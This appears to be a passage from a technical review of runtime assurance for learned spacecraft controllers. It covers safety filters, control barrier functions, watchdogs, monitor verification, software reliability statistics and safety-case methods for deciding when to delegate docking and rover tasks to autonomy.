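Spacecraft already have safe mode, which Hobbs and colleagues call a rudimentary form of runtime assurance in their 2025 account of STARS, the Air Force satellite inspection programme. Safe mode protects the spacecraft by interrupting the mission, whereas the STARS team wanted checks that would let the spacecraft keep working.

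### Safe sets and backup controllers

A monitor has to act before the spacecraft breaks a limit. Suppose a 12-kilogram chaser with a 1-newton thruster is 10 metres from its partner and closing at 2 metres per second. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 24 metres to stop. Engineers therefore define a safe set, the states from which some available command can always keep the spacecraft within its limits. At 10 metres, this chaser is in the safe set only if it closes at less than about 1.3 metres per second.

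A switching monitor predicts the state each command would put the spacecraft in one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over.

An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set, like the stopping distance above. An implicit monitor simulates what the backup controller would do and checks that the path stays within the limits. It needs no formula for the safe set, but it takes more computing and only covers the time it simulates. A chaser that is safe for the next 20 seconds may still crash after 30, unless the backup controller takes it to a state where it can remain safely.

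In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021), the backup controller steers the chaser onto a parking ellipse. A chaser released at rest 100 metres above its partner drifts away, but one that starts by moving backwards at about 0.2 metres per second circles the partner once per orbit, on an ellipse 200 metres high and 400 metres long. The chaser needs no fuel to stay there, so a thruster failure would not cause a collision.

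Mars rovers have an easier backup because they can stop. While driving, Curiosity runs safety checks eight times a second. Its software compares readings such as the rover's tilt, suspension angles and motor currents with preset limits, and stops the rover if a reading exceeds its limit. At about 4 centimetres per second, the rover moves only half a centimetre between checks, so it can usually stop in time. A docking spacecraft can't stop so quickly, so its monitor has to predict problems before they occur.

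Switching can waste fuel if the monitor immediately returns control to a network that repeats the same error. If the network adds 0.1 metres per second each time and the backup removes it, 50 cycles use up 10 metres per second of the spacecraft's capacity to change speed. Dunlap and colleagues therefore propose several levels of response. A filter can make frequent small corrections. If that is not enough, a backup takes over and stays in control until a set condition is met. If the backup also fails, the spacecraft enters safe mode.

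### The control barrier condition

Switching to the backup controller discards the network's whole command, even when a small change would be enough. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the spacecraft in the safe set, often using a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin remains.

In their docking example, Dunlap and colleagues limit the chaser's speed v according to its distance d from the partner:

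v ≤ ν₀ + ν₁d

They set ν₀ to 0.2 metres per second and ν₁ to four times the partner's angular speed, or about 0.0041 per second. The permitted speed therefore falls from 0.61 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 10 metres. The remaining margin is the barrier function:

h = ν₀ + ν₁d − v

The chaser is within the limit when h is zero or more. The control barrier condition restricts how fast the margin may shrink:

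dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here α is a positive constant that engineers choose. When h is large, the margin can shrink quickly. When h reaches zero, dh/dt can no longer be negative, so a chaser that starts within the limit stays within it.

Suppose the chaser approaches in a straight line along the partner's orbit, where orbital motion doesn't change its closing speed as long as it stays on the line. The distance falls at rate v, so dh/dt = −ν₁v − a, where a is the acceleration towards the partner. Substituting this into the condition gives:

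a ≤ αh − ν₁v

The table shows the result when α is 0.05 per second and the network always commands the full 1 newton towards the partner.

| Distance | Speed limit | Closing speed | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.17 N towards the partner |
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.04 N towards the partner |
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 0.61 m/s | Braking of at least 0.03 N |
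| 10 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.24 m/s | Braking of at least 0.01 N |
| 10 m | 0.24 m/s | 0.30 m/s | Braking of at least 0.05 N |

In the last row, the chaser is already over the speed limit, and the filter brings it back under. All the braking forces are small compared with the thruster's 1 newton, which leaves a wide margin for a weak thruster or an inaccurate model. But an approach from 100 metres at the speed limit takes about four and a half minutes, whereas full acceleration followed by full braking would take little more than one minute.

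With several limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the network's that satisfies every barrier condition. The STARS team enforced 14 limits at once, on things such as separation, speed, temperature, battery charge and the Sun's direction. It could not write a limit on total fuel use as a barrier function, so it used switching for that. Limits can conflict, leaving no command that satisfies them all, so engineers have to decide which ones the spacecraft may break. The STARS interface lets operators rank the limits.

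Proving that a filter enforces a limit does not show that engineers chose the right limit. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) sets a stricter docking speed limit, about 0.38 metres per second at 100 metres, and applies it only as a small penalty during training.

### Changing the target

Engineers sometimes cannot change the thrust or wheel commands because another supplier wrote the low-level control software. They can then use a command governor, which changes the controller's target instead of its output. For example, if an operator asks a satellite to point its sensor 20 degrees from the Sun, the governor can pass on the nearest direction that is 45 degrees from the Sun.

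Checking targets gives weaker protection than filtering the actuator commands. Two targets can each be 50 degrees from the Sun but on opposite sides, so that the shortest turn between them sweeps the sensor across it. To prevent this, the governor would have to add an intermediate target that takes the sensor around the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues note that checks on targets tend to intervene more often than necessary and cannot directly limit torque or turning speed.

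### Watchdogs

A filter that keeps a satellite's sensor away from the Sun may not show that the network has stopped pointing the sensor at anything useful, so a watchdog has to check for that.

BetterNet, the watchdog in the 2026 framework, uses the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network calculates between input and output. Engineers run the network in simulation, record its activations and whether it met its requirements, and fit a statistical model that links the two. In flight, the model uses the network's current activations to predict performance and calculate an outlier score, which measures how far the situation is from those in the simulated data.

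A low prediction with a low outlier score is a warning to act on, like BetterNet's during the CubeSat flight. When the outlier score is high, even a good prediction deserves little trust, because the input is unlike the data the model was fitted to.

When a watchdog issues a warning, the spacecraft could switch to a simpler controller that can also finish the task, while the filter continues to enforce the hard limits. This combination also helps in flight tests, because the filter can correct a command and let the test continue where operators would otherwise end it. The watchdog cannot replace the filter, because its warning is only a statistical estimate.

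### What the checks do to training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to study how an active check affects reinforcement learning. They compared four kinds of check and several ways of connecting them to training, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They ran each trained controller 100 times, and evaluated controllers with and without the check to test whether they depended on it.

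Researchers have concluded that training a controller with a safety filter always carries a risk that the controller will come to depend on it. A docking network could learn to fire its thruster at full power and leave the braking to the filter. It would dock slowly and safely with the filter on, but with it off, a chaser starting at rest 100 metres away would hit its target at about 4 metres per second. The STARS team found that penalising the network whenever the filter intervened helped to prevent this dependence.

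Hamilton and colleagues also found unfair comparisons in earlier research on safe training. Some studies gave the unprotected controllers harder starting conditions, or trained them on situations where a real vehicle would already have crashed. When Hamilton's team removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. A low violation count is therefore poor evidence for a method unless the protected and unprotected controllers faced the same starting conditions.

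### Computing time

A filter has to finish running before the next command is due. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed filters for a satellite inspection task that allows 100 milliseconds per command.

| Filter | Typical time, radiation-tolerant processor | Longest time, radiation-tolerant processor | Longest time, commercial boards |
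|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms | 148 ms |
| Implicit | 0.5–5.6 ms | 9.2 ms | 543 ms |
| Discrete-time | 3.9–14.9 ms | Stopped at 60 s | 579 ms |

The discrete-time filter predicts the state at the next step, which usually requires a slower, less predictable solver. The published conclusion is that every other configuration can run ten times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per run. But the explicit filter took 148 milliseconds on one commercial board, and the implicit filter took even longer on another. Both delays came from test states that might have been unsafe, where a filter matters most. The spread of the results suggests that the 148 milliseconds was a single slow run in 1,000.

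The STARS overview gives a run time of under 2 milliseconds. This holds for the networks and the explicit filter on the radiation-tolerant processor, but the networks alone took up to 5.3 milliseconds on a commercial board. The tests used Python on the commercial boards and C++ on the radiation-tolerant processor, so the times can't be used to tell which hardware is faster.

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) argues that onboard optimisation does not suit small satellites at all. The explicit filter's speed weakens this objection, but the radiation-tolerant board can draw nearly 40 watts, which is a lot for a CubeSat.

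### Proving the monitor's code

A monitor can also fail because of a mistake in its code. Copilot, a language that NASA uses for monitors on experimental vehicles, lets engineers describe a monitor at a high level and generates a C program from the description. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool for proving that the generated program matches the description.

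One CopilotVerifier example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and calls for heat below 18 degrees. The thermostat's description treats the readings as an endless stream, while the C program keeps only five in memory and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier proves that the two agree at the start and that if they agree at one step, they also agree at the next, so they always agree. The proof has 44 smaller goals, which the tool proves automatically.

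The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory. One was in a function that returns the sign of a number. For an input of zero, it gave 0 in the description but 1 in the C program. A bug like this could make a monitor act at the wrong moment.

The researchers also used the tool on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. In addition to the proof, the team ran randomised tests to check that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits and did not crash.

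The proof relies on other software, including a standard C compiler and a model of the code it produces. CopilotVerifier checks code compiled with almost no optimisation, so users who optimise the final program must trust the compiler to preserve its meaning. The tool also checks that the specification and the compiled code perform the same floating-point calculations in the same order, but it does not check whether rounding errors are harmless.

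Scott and colleagues point out that this verifies a monitor but does not validate it. For a docking monitor, CopilotVerifier could prove that the code calculates 0.2 + 0.0041d correctly, but not that d is the true distance.

### Where the argument fails

If a filter uses the same navigation estimate as the controller, an error in that estimate can make both fail. If DART had carried the docking filter described above, the filter would have allowed a speed of 0.73 metres per second at the moment of impact, because the navigation software estimated that the other satellite was 130 metres away. A watchdog might also miss the error, since a wrong but plausible position can produce ordinary activations.

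Engineers can allow for measurement errors of a known size by lowering the monitor's speed limit. If the measured distance could be 10 metres too long and the measured speed 0.05 metres per second too low, the limit should fall from 0.61 to 0.52 metres per second at 100 metres, and from 0.24 to 0.15 at 10 metres. This protects the spacecraft only while the real errors stay within those bounds, so a separate sensor for the monitor is better where the project can afford one.

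The argument also works only if the backup is simpler than the task. LeLaR's safety cage could let its satellite drift, but a lander cannot wait for long, because hovering above the Moon for a minute uses as much fuel as changing speed by about 97 metres per second. A monitor can reject a bad engine command during descent, but whatever replaces the network must still land the spacecraft, so it needs nearly all the evidence that the network would have needed.

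A monitor that intervenes too often can lose the mission, just as a rocket's pressure monitor can end a healthy launch. At ten checks a second, a four-and-a-half-minute approach involves about 2,700 checks. If any false alarm ends the attempt, no more than about one check in 270,000 can produce a false alarm if 99 per cent of approaches are to finish.

A spacecraft can also stay within its safety limits and still fail its task. Arora and colleagues trained a simulated CubeSat to dock with a method that cut off future rewards when the satellite broke a limit. This is a training method rather than an onboard monitor, but it shows the problem. The satellite entered the docking corridor in only 3.7 per cent of attempts and never completed the task. The limits became stricter near the target, so it could earn almost the full reward at no risk by hovering just outside.

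| Training method | Compliance with limits | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 83.9% | More than 79.4% |
| Cut-off rewards | 97.1% | None |
| Cut-off rewards plus a separate signal for success | 94.5% | 79.4% |

By compliance alone, the satellite that never docked was the best of the three.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a language-model agent that designs controllers. Its docking runs start on the far side of a keep-out sphere, so a straight path to the target would cross the sphere. A design counts only if at least 80 per cent of 128 test approaches succeed and none enters the sphere. Even then, zero violations in 128 independent runs would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 2.3 per cent.

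In simple cases, a controller can be proven to reach its goal. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that a spacecraft docking in two dimensions under a network's control would always reach its partner from anywhere in a bounded region, and would never dock too fast. A safety filter doesn't guarantee that the spacecraft will reach its partner. But the STARS team acknowledges that the proof technique only works for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion.

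### Evidence the monitor needs

Even a short proof about a filter needs an independent check, because the filter is the part of the system that nobody should have to take on trust. Dunlap and colleagues (2021) prove that the chaser has enough thrust to obey the speed limit at distances of up to 10 kilometres. But they compare 1 newton of force directly with a required acceleration of about 0.29 metres per second squared, without dividing by the chaser's mass. A 12-kilogram chaser can accelerate at only 0.083 metres per second squared, so the condition in the proof holds only up to about 2.9 kilometres. A separate limit of 10 metres per second along each axis probably keeps the conclusion true, and the error doesn't affect the 100-metre example.

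| What could be wrong | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Some "safe" states have no way out | An independently checked proof that includes mass, delays and weak thrusters |
| The code differs from the design | A proof like CopilotVerifier's, and tests of the final compiled program |
| The filter answers too late | Timing on the flight processor, including unsafe states, and tests with no answer at all |
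| The navigation estimate is wrong | Injected position and speed errors, inside and beyond the assumed bounds |
| The backup does not take over properly | Closed-loop tests in which engineers force the monitor to intervene |
| The monitor stops the mission from succeeding | Complete simulated missions with the monitor on, counting successes and unnecessary interventions |

Timing tests need many runs because the filter acts so often. In 10,000 runs on the radiation-tolerant processor, the explicit filter took at most 0.42 milliseconds, far below the 100-millisecond limit. If we ignore that margin and count only the runs, 10,000 without a late answer would still be compatible with a late rate of about 0.03 per cent, or roughly 260 late answers a day at ten commands a second. The true rate is probably much lower, but the flight software still needs a rule for when the filter doesn't answer,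 such as switching to the backup.

A project that retrains its network can keep most of this evidence, because the safe set, the filter's code and the backup stay the same. But it has to repeat the complete simulated missions, since the new network may succeed less often or trigger the filter more often. It also has to refit the watchdog, because retraining changes the activations the watchdog uses.

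## Combining the evidence into a decision to delegate

No test programme can show directly that software fails less than once in a billion hours. To support that claim at 95 per cent confidence, one unit would have to run without failure for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Few spacecraft functions need a rate that low, but many less demanding claims would also take too long to test. Teams therefore have to combine tests with other evidence and decide when the total is enough.

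### Why testing runs out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. That means an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testers running one unit would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units, they would still wait 114 years.

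The pair also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

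Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Ordinary testing cannot establish independence either, because two versions might fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

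Testing faster than real time helps if the system makes decisions slowly. If software makes one decision an hour and testers can run it at ten decisions a second, testing would take about 32 years instead of 1.1 million. If it makes one decision a day, testing would take about 16 months. Software that picks rocks comes close to this case, but a docking controller that issues ten commands a second does not. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

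Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, specialists in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record entitles an observer to expect. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Adding this up over every possible rate, with none favoured in advance, gives 1/t. The same sum for t + s hours gives 1/(t + s). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with t clean hours will run for another s:

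P = t / (t + s)

On its test record alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 99.9 per cent sure of a ten-hour operation, a team would need 9,990 failure-free hours. Any stronger claim needs other evidence.

### Adding prior evidence

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, so a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

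Bayesian methods can combine test results with other evidence. An assessor states how confident they were in the system before testing, then updates that confidence with the results. But nobody can justify an exact starting probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and assumes the least favourable case consistent with that statement.

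Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the team wants to rule out. In the worst case, a good system is only just good and fails at rate ε. A bad one is only just bad and fails at a rate barely above p, which gives it the best chance of passing the tests. After n clean runs, the confidence C that the true rate is at most p is:

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

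The table uses ε = 1 in 10,000, p = 1 in 1,000 and a target confidence of 95 per cent.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

The ordinary sample-size formula requires 2,995 runs for the same claim, so a weak prior does not reduce the number of runs needed. Research on self-driving cars has produced similar findings. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that conservative Bayesian inference could make the required testing feasible when assessors already have fairly high confidence in the vehicle. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cautions that the other evidence must support very strong prior beliefs, and that the method does not solve the problem of demonstrating extremely low failure rates.

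For a docking controller, the 90 per cent would have to come from sources such as a proof of its safety filter, a review of its code, or the record of a closely related system. A team that bases the 90 per cent on its simulations cannot also count those simulations among the 830 runs.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic, because software with a poor failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst case depends on the claim being assessed, so a team that has calculated a conservative failure rate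 needs a separate calculation for the chance of surviving the next 50 dockings.

Records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a monitor that raises two false alarms and misses two dangers in 50,000 checks. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not distinguish them, and they found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

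### The safety case

Even a sound calculation covers only one claim about a system. A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A good safety case also records doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters.

For example, a docking team might claim that its chaser will never approach the station faster than the speed limit. The argument would be that a filter corrects any command that would break the limit, and the evidence would be a proof of the filter's design and tests of its code. One defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, is that the filter may use the wrong distance to the station, as DART's software did. The team can then add a separate distance sensor, show how large an error the filter tolerates, or list the doubt as unresolved so that whoever signs the approval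 can see it.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out how to build such an argument for a learned component. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages, and each ends with a piece of the written argument:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure on a model.
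3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the model independently of the development tests.
6. Install it and test it in the whole system.

The second stage needs the most judgement. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. This becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Someone has to justify the 10 per cent, and a poor choice would undermine every later test. If the model fails verification, the team returns to an earlier stage, possibly to the requirements.

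The full AMLAS process produces 34 items of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system. AMLAS doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. The wider project does, and can base it on an existing system, a standard or the views of people who know the setting. AMLAS focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits a rock classifier or a landing camera better than the pointing and docking controllers in earlier sections, which learned by trial and error. Hawkins and colleagues expect their advice on requirements and data to help with those controllers too.

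### Aerosafe and the MDA Space study

European space projects go through formal reviews that AMLAS was not written for. Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, a presentation from the spacecraft manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, describes a method called Aerosafe that fits the AMLAS activities into the ECSS reviews. Aerosafe scales the evidence with criticality:

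| Category | Evidence for the learned software |
|---|---|
| C | Basic testing and documentation |
| B | Checks on the data, plus independent verification and validation of the model |
| A | Formal verification, redundancy, continuous monitoring and analysis of what can be proved |

People other than the developers check the requirements, data, accuracy and deployment risks of category A and B models. The safety case states a confidence level for each part of the argument. Aerosafe covers category A, which the ECSS machine learning handbook leaves out. But Petrucci says formal verification and detailed simulation are resource-intensive and that rare cases and shifts in the data remain unsolved problems. He reports no project that has used the method, so nobody yet knows whether a large network could pass the category A checks.

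MDA Space, a Canadian maker of space robots, has tried parts of a safety case on an actual model. Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025), in *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, describe ground software that checks a robot's data for signs of failure. Operators and rule-based checks still monitor the same data, and the team's guiding principle is that adding AI should make the system safer. One branch of the safety case deals with limiting what the AI can do, and the other with showing that it reduces risk overall. The team listed possible operator complacency as a doubt to answer.

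Its early test results show why the argument needs several kinds of evidence. The engineers wrote 15 rules for how the model should respond to changed inputs. Under one rule, shifting a normal event by a second should not make it look like a fault. For the five rules with published results, the best models failed 30 of 150 tests each. Either the models are fragile or the engineers' expectations were wrong, and either problem matters to an operator who will act on the alarms.

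The combinatorial tests looked better, with the model passing 96.6 per cent of 3,970 cases. However, this pass rate almost equals the share of real anomalies that the model detected, 96.7 per cent, so nearly all the cases must have contained an anomaly. The tests therefore provide hardly any evidence about false alarms, which would lead operators to ignore the software.

### Four tests of "enough"

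A safety case organises the evidence but needs a standard to meet, and people in the field hold different ones.

Butler and Finelli's figures come from the tradition of requiring a fixed failure probability. A team can set this probability before testing, and an outsider can check it. The approach works for moderate failure rates and well-described conditions, but nobody can demonstrate very low rates, and for autonomous software the probability always depends on an assumed mix of situations.

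Others ask only that the software do at least as well as the people or system it replaces. The MDA Space principle is one example, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists similar tests in railway safety, medical device approval and car standards. This test suits a satellite operator better than a Mars lander, which has no human baseline. However, few control rooms have measured their own error rate. Even if one had measured a rate of one serious error in 1,000 decisions, the software would need to make 2,995 decisions without a serious error to show that it was no worse. Operators also catch each other's mistakes, so comparing the software with one person working alone would set the standard too low.

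Expected loss, the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost, is closer to how agencies set risk classes. Ashmore's argument fits this approach, since he wants reliability figures to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Expected loss explains why a rock picker needs less evidence than a docking controller. It fails when the cost is enormous and the probability is a guess, because if the guess is off by a factor of 100, so is the expected loss. It also puts a price on lives, which many of the people exposed to the risk would reject.

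The trust readiness levels of Hobbs and colleagues use operators' acceptance as the standard. Software that operators don't accept stays switched off. Ono and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which engineers would build confidence in adaptive spacecraft as examiners do with pilots, by observing acceptable behaviour within set bounds. The analogy is weak because a network's good behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in the next less reliably than a pilot's does. Operators' trust also follows the evidence only loosely, so they should be able to veto a delegation, but their approval alone should not justify one.

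Expected loss is the most useful of the four for deciding how much evidence to gather, provided that the project also sets an absolute limit on the chance of killing anyone. The project can then compare delegation with ground control to judge whether delegation is worth any risk at all.

### A rock target and a crewed docking

All figures in this comparison are illustrative. Suppose that a badly chosen rock wastes $10,000 of rover time and that the software chooses badly seven times in 100. The expected loss is $700 per choice. A collision with a crewed space station might cost $10 billion, not counting harm to the crew. To keep the expected loss per docking to the same $700, the chance of a collision would have to be 7 in 100 million. Showing that directly would take about 43 million dockings without a collision.

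A project can make the docking claim manageable by splitting it into separate claims about the controller and its safeguards. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100,000 dockings. The controller may then issue a dangerous series of commands in one docking in 100, provided the filter and abort system miss no more than one such series in 1,000. The team needs 299 clean runs of the controller and 2,995 clean runs in which testers force the filter to intervene. Both campaigns are practical in simulation.

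However, multiplying the two figures assumes that the failures are independent. If one wrong navigation estimate defeats both systems in one docking in 10,000, the total becomes 11 collisions in 100,000 dockings, 11 times the limit. Further tests of the controller would not reduce that shared risk. Any additional money should go first to a separate distance sensor for the filter and to tests that inject navigation faults.

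| Evidence | Rock target for a laser | Docking with a crewed station |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 archived images, scored against scientists' choices; 80 good choices would be enough | 299 controller runs and 2,995 forced interventions, in a model checked against flight data, plus a search for likely failures |
| Off-nominal tests | 50 images that are dark, corrupted or without rocks, or that show the Sun or the rover itself | 40 faults at 5 distances and 3 sizes, or 600 runs, with the worst 50 repeated on hardware |
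| Proof | Only for the code that keeps the laser off the rover and the camera off the Sun | The filter's limits, its compiled code, and an escape route from every permitted state with one thruster dead |
| Flight steps | 10 recommendations that scientists review, then routine use | Simulated partner, distant partner, uncrewed target, then the station with approval at each phase |
| Fallback | Skip the measurement; scientists choose the next day | Retreat on a separate sensor, with an abort command for the crew |

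The rock picker's pointing limits need the strictest evidence, because only a mistake there could damage the rover. The choice of rock needs very little, and AEGIS has been worth having on Mars despite some poor choices. Testing rock choice to one error in 1,000 would waste money that could be spent on the pointing code.

The docking flights are a check on the simulation. They are too few to establish a failure rate, since even twenty successes in twenty approaches would support a success rate of only about 86 per cent. Before each flight, the team should write down the range of results the simulation predicts. If an approach succeeds but its results fall outside that range, the model needs repair before the next step.

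Retreat also becomes a weaker fallback as the chaser gets closer, because there may not be time for it in the last metre. The case for delegating that last metre has to depend on contact at the permitted speed being harmless, which hardware tests of the docking port would need to show. Human-rating rules would add many more requirements, including a crew override.

If all this evidence revealed no problems, it would be reasonable to delegate the approach with crew approval at each phase, then remove the approvals one at a time, starting farthest from the station. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar method for self-driving cars, which its developers call "confidence bootstrapping". The assessor makes a cautious prediction about a limited number of future trips, allows only those trips, and then updates the prediction. By the simple rule at the start of this section, with dockings in place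 of hours, 100 supervised dockings without a failure would give about a 91 per cent chance that the next ten go well. That is too low for a crewed station, so the permission would also have to depend on the filter's proof.

### What should reopen the decision

Approval applies to a specific combination of software, conditions and fallbacks. If the safety case records all three for each piece of evidence, a team can see which claims lose support when one of them changes.

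If a software patch touches only the code that formats images, a review of the links between programs may be enough. If it touches navigation, the team has to repeat the closed-loop and fault tests. DART shows what can go wrong when a team skips these tests after what looks like a small adjustment to a filter.

A retrained network may be better on average but worse in some situations. A team can run the old and new networks on the same scenarios and examine every case that the old one passed and the new one failed. If the old network failed 10 of 3,000 scenarios and the new one failed 6, the new one is an improvement only if those 6 are not new and more dangerous failures.

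Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. Difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones, though a direct calculation from their stated assumptions gives nearer 160. Each additional winter scenario adds less evidence, because winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse.

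Spacecraft usually move the other way, from easier conditions to harder ones. When ispace changed Hakuto-R's landing site from a plain to a crater, nobody could have argued that the new approach was no worse than the old one, so the earlier simulations should have counted as almost no evidence for landing on the new terrain. The method also doesn't cover changes to the software itself, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work.

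Operating data should be able to reopen the decision even if no one has deliberately changed anything. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that uses machine learning to steer while taxiing and must switch the learned component off when the aircraft strays. The designers' assumptions hold if the switch-off fails no more than twice in ten taxi runs. In one example, the calculated risk rises past its target although no accident has occurred, and this alone is a reason to reopen the approval. In another, operators let the aircraft stray farther before it must switch the component off. Failure must still be measured the original way, or the record will improve merely because the definition changed. A docking team that widens its corridor could likewise keep counting every deviation beyond the original one.

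The stakes and the fallback can also change. If a rover loses its backup computer, or a cargo spacecraft starts to carry people, the case for trusting its software is weaker even though the software is the same.

Ono and colleagues argue that spacecraft that adapt during a mission need continuous validation. They propose "test-while-you-fly" for slow work such as driving a rover, where a team can try a new ability as it becomes useful and stop if it goes badly. They exclude short, irreversible phases such as flybys, which must go right the first time. A docking approach falls between these cases because the spacecraft can practise most of it and retreat. A retrained controller could therefore regain authority over the distant phases through tests in flight, but the team would have to gather the evidence for the last metres beforehand.
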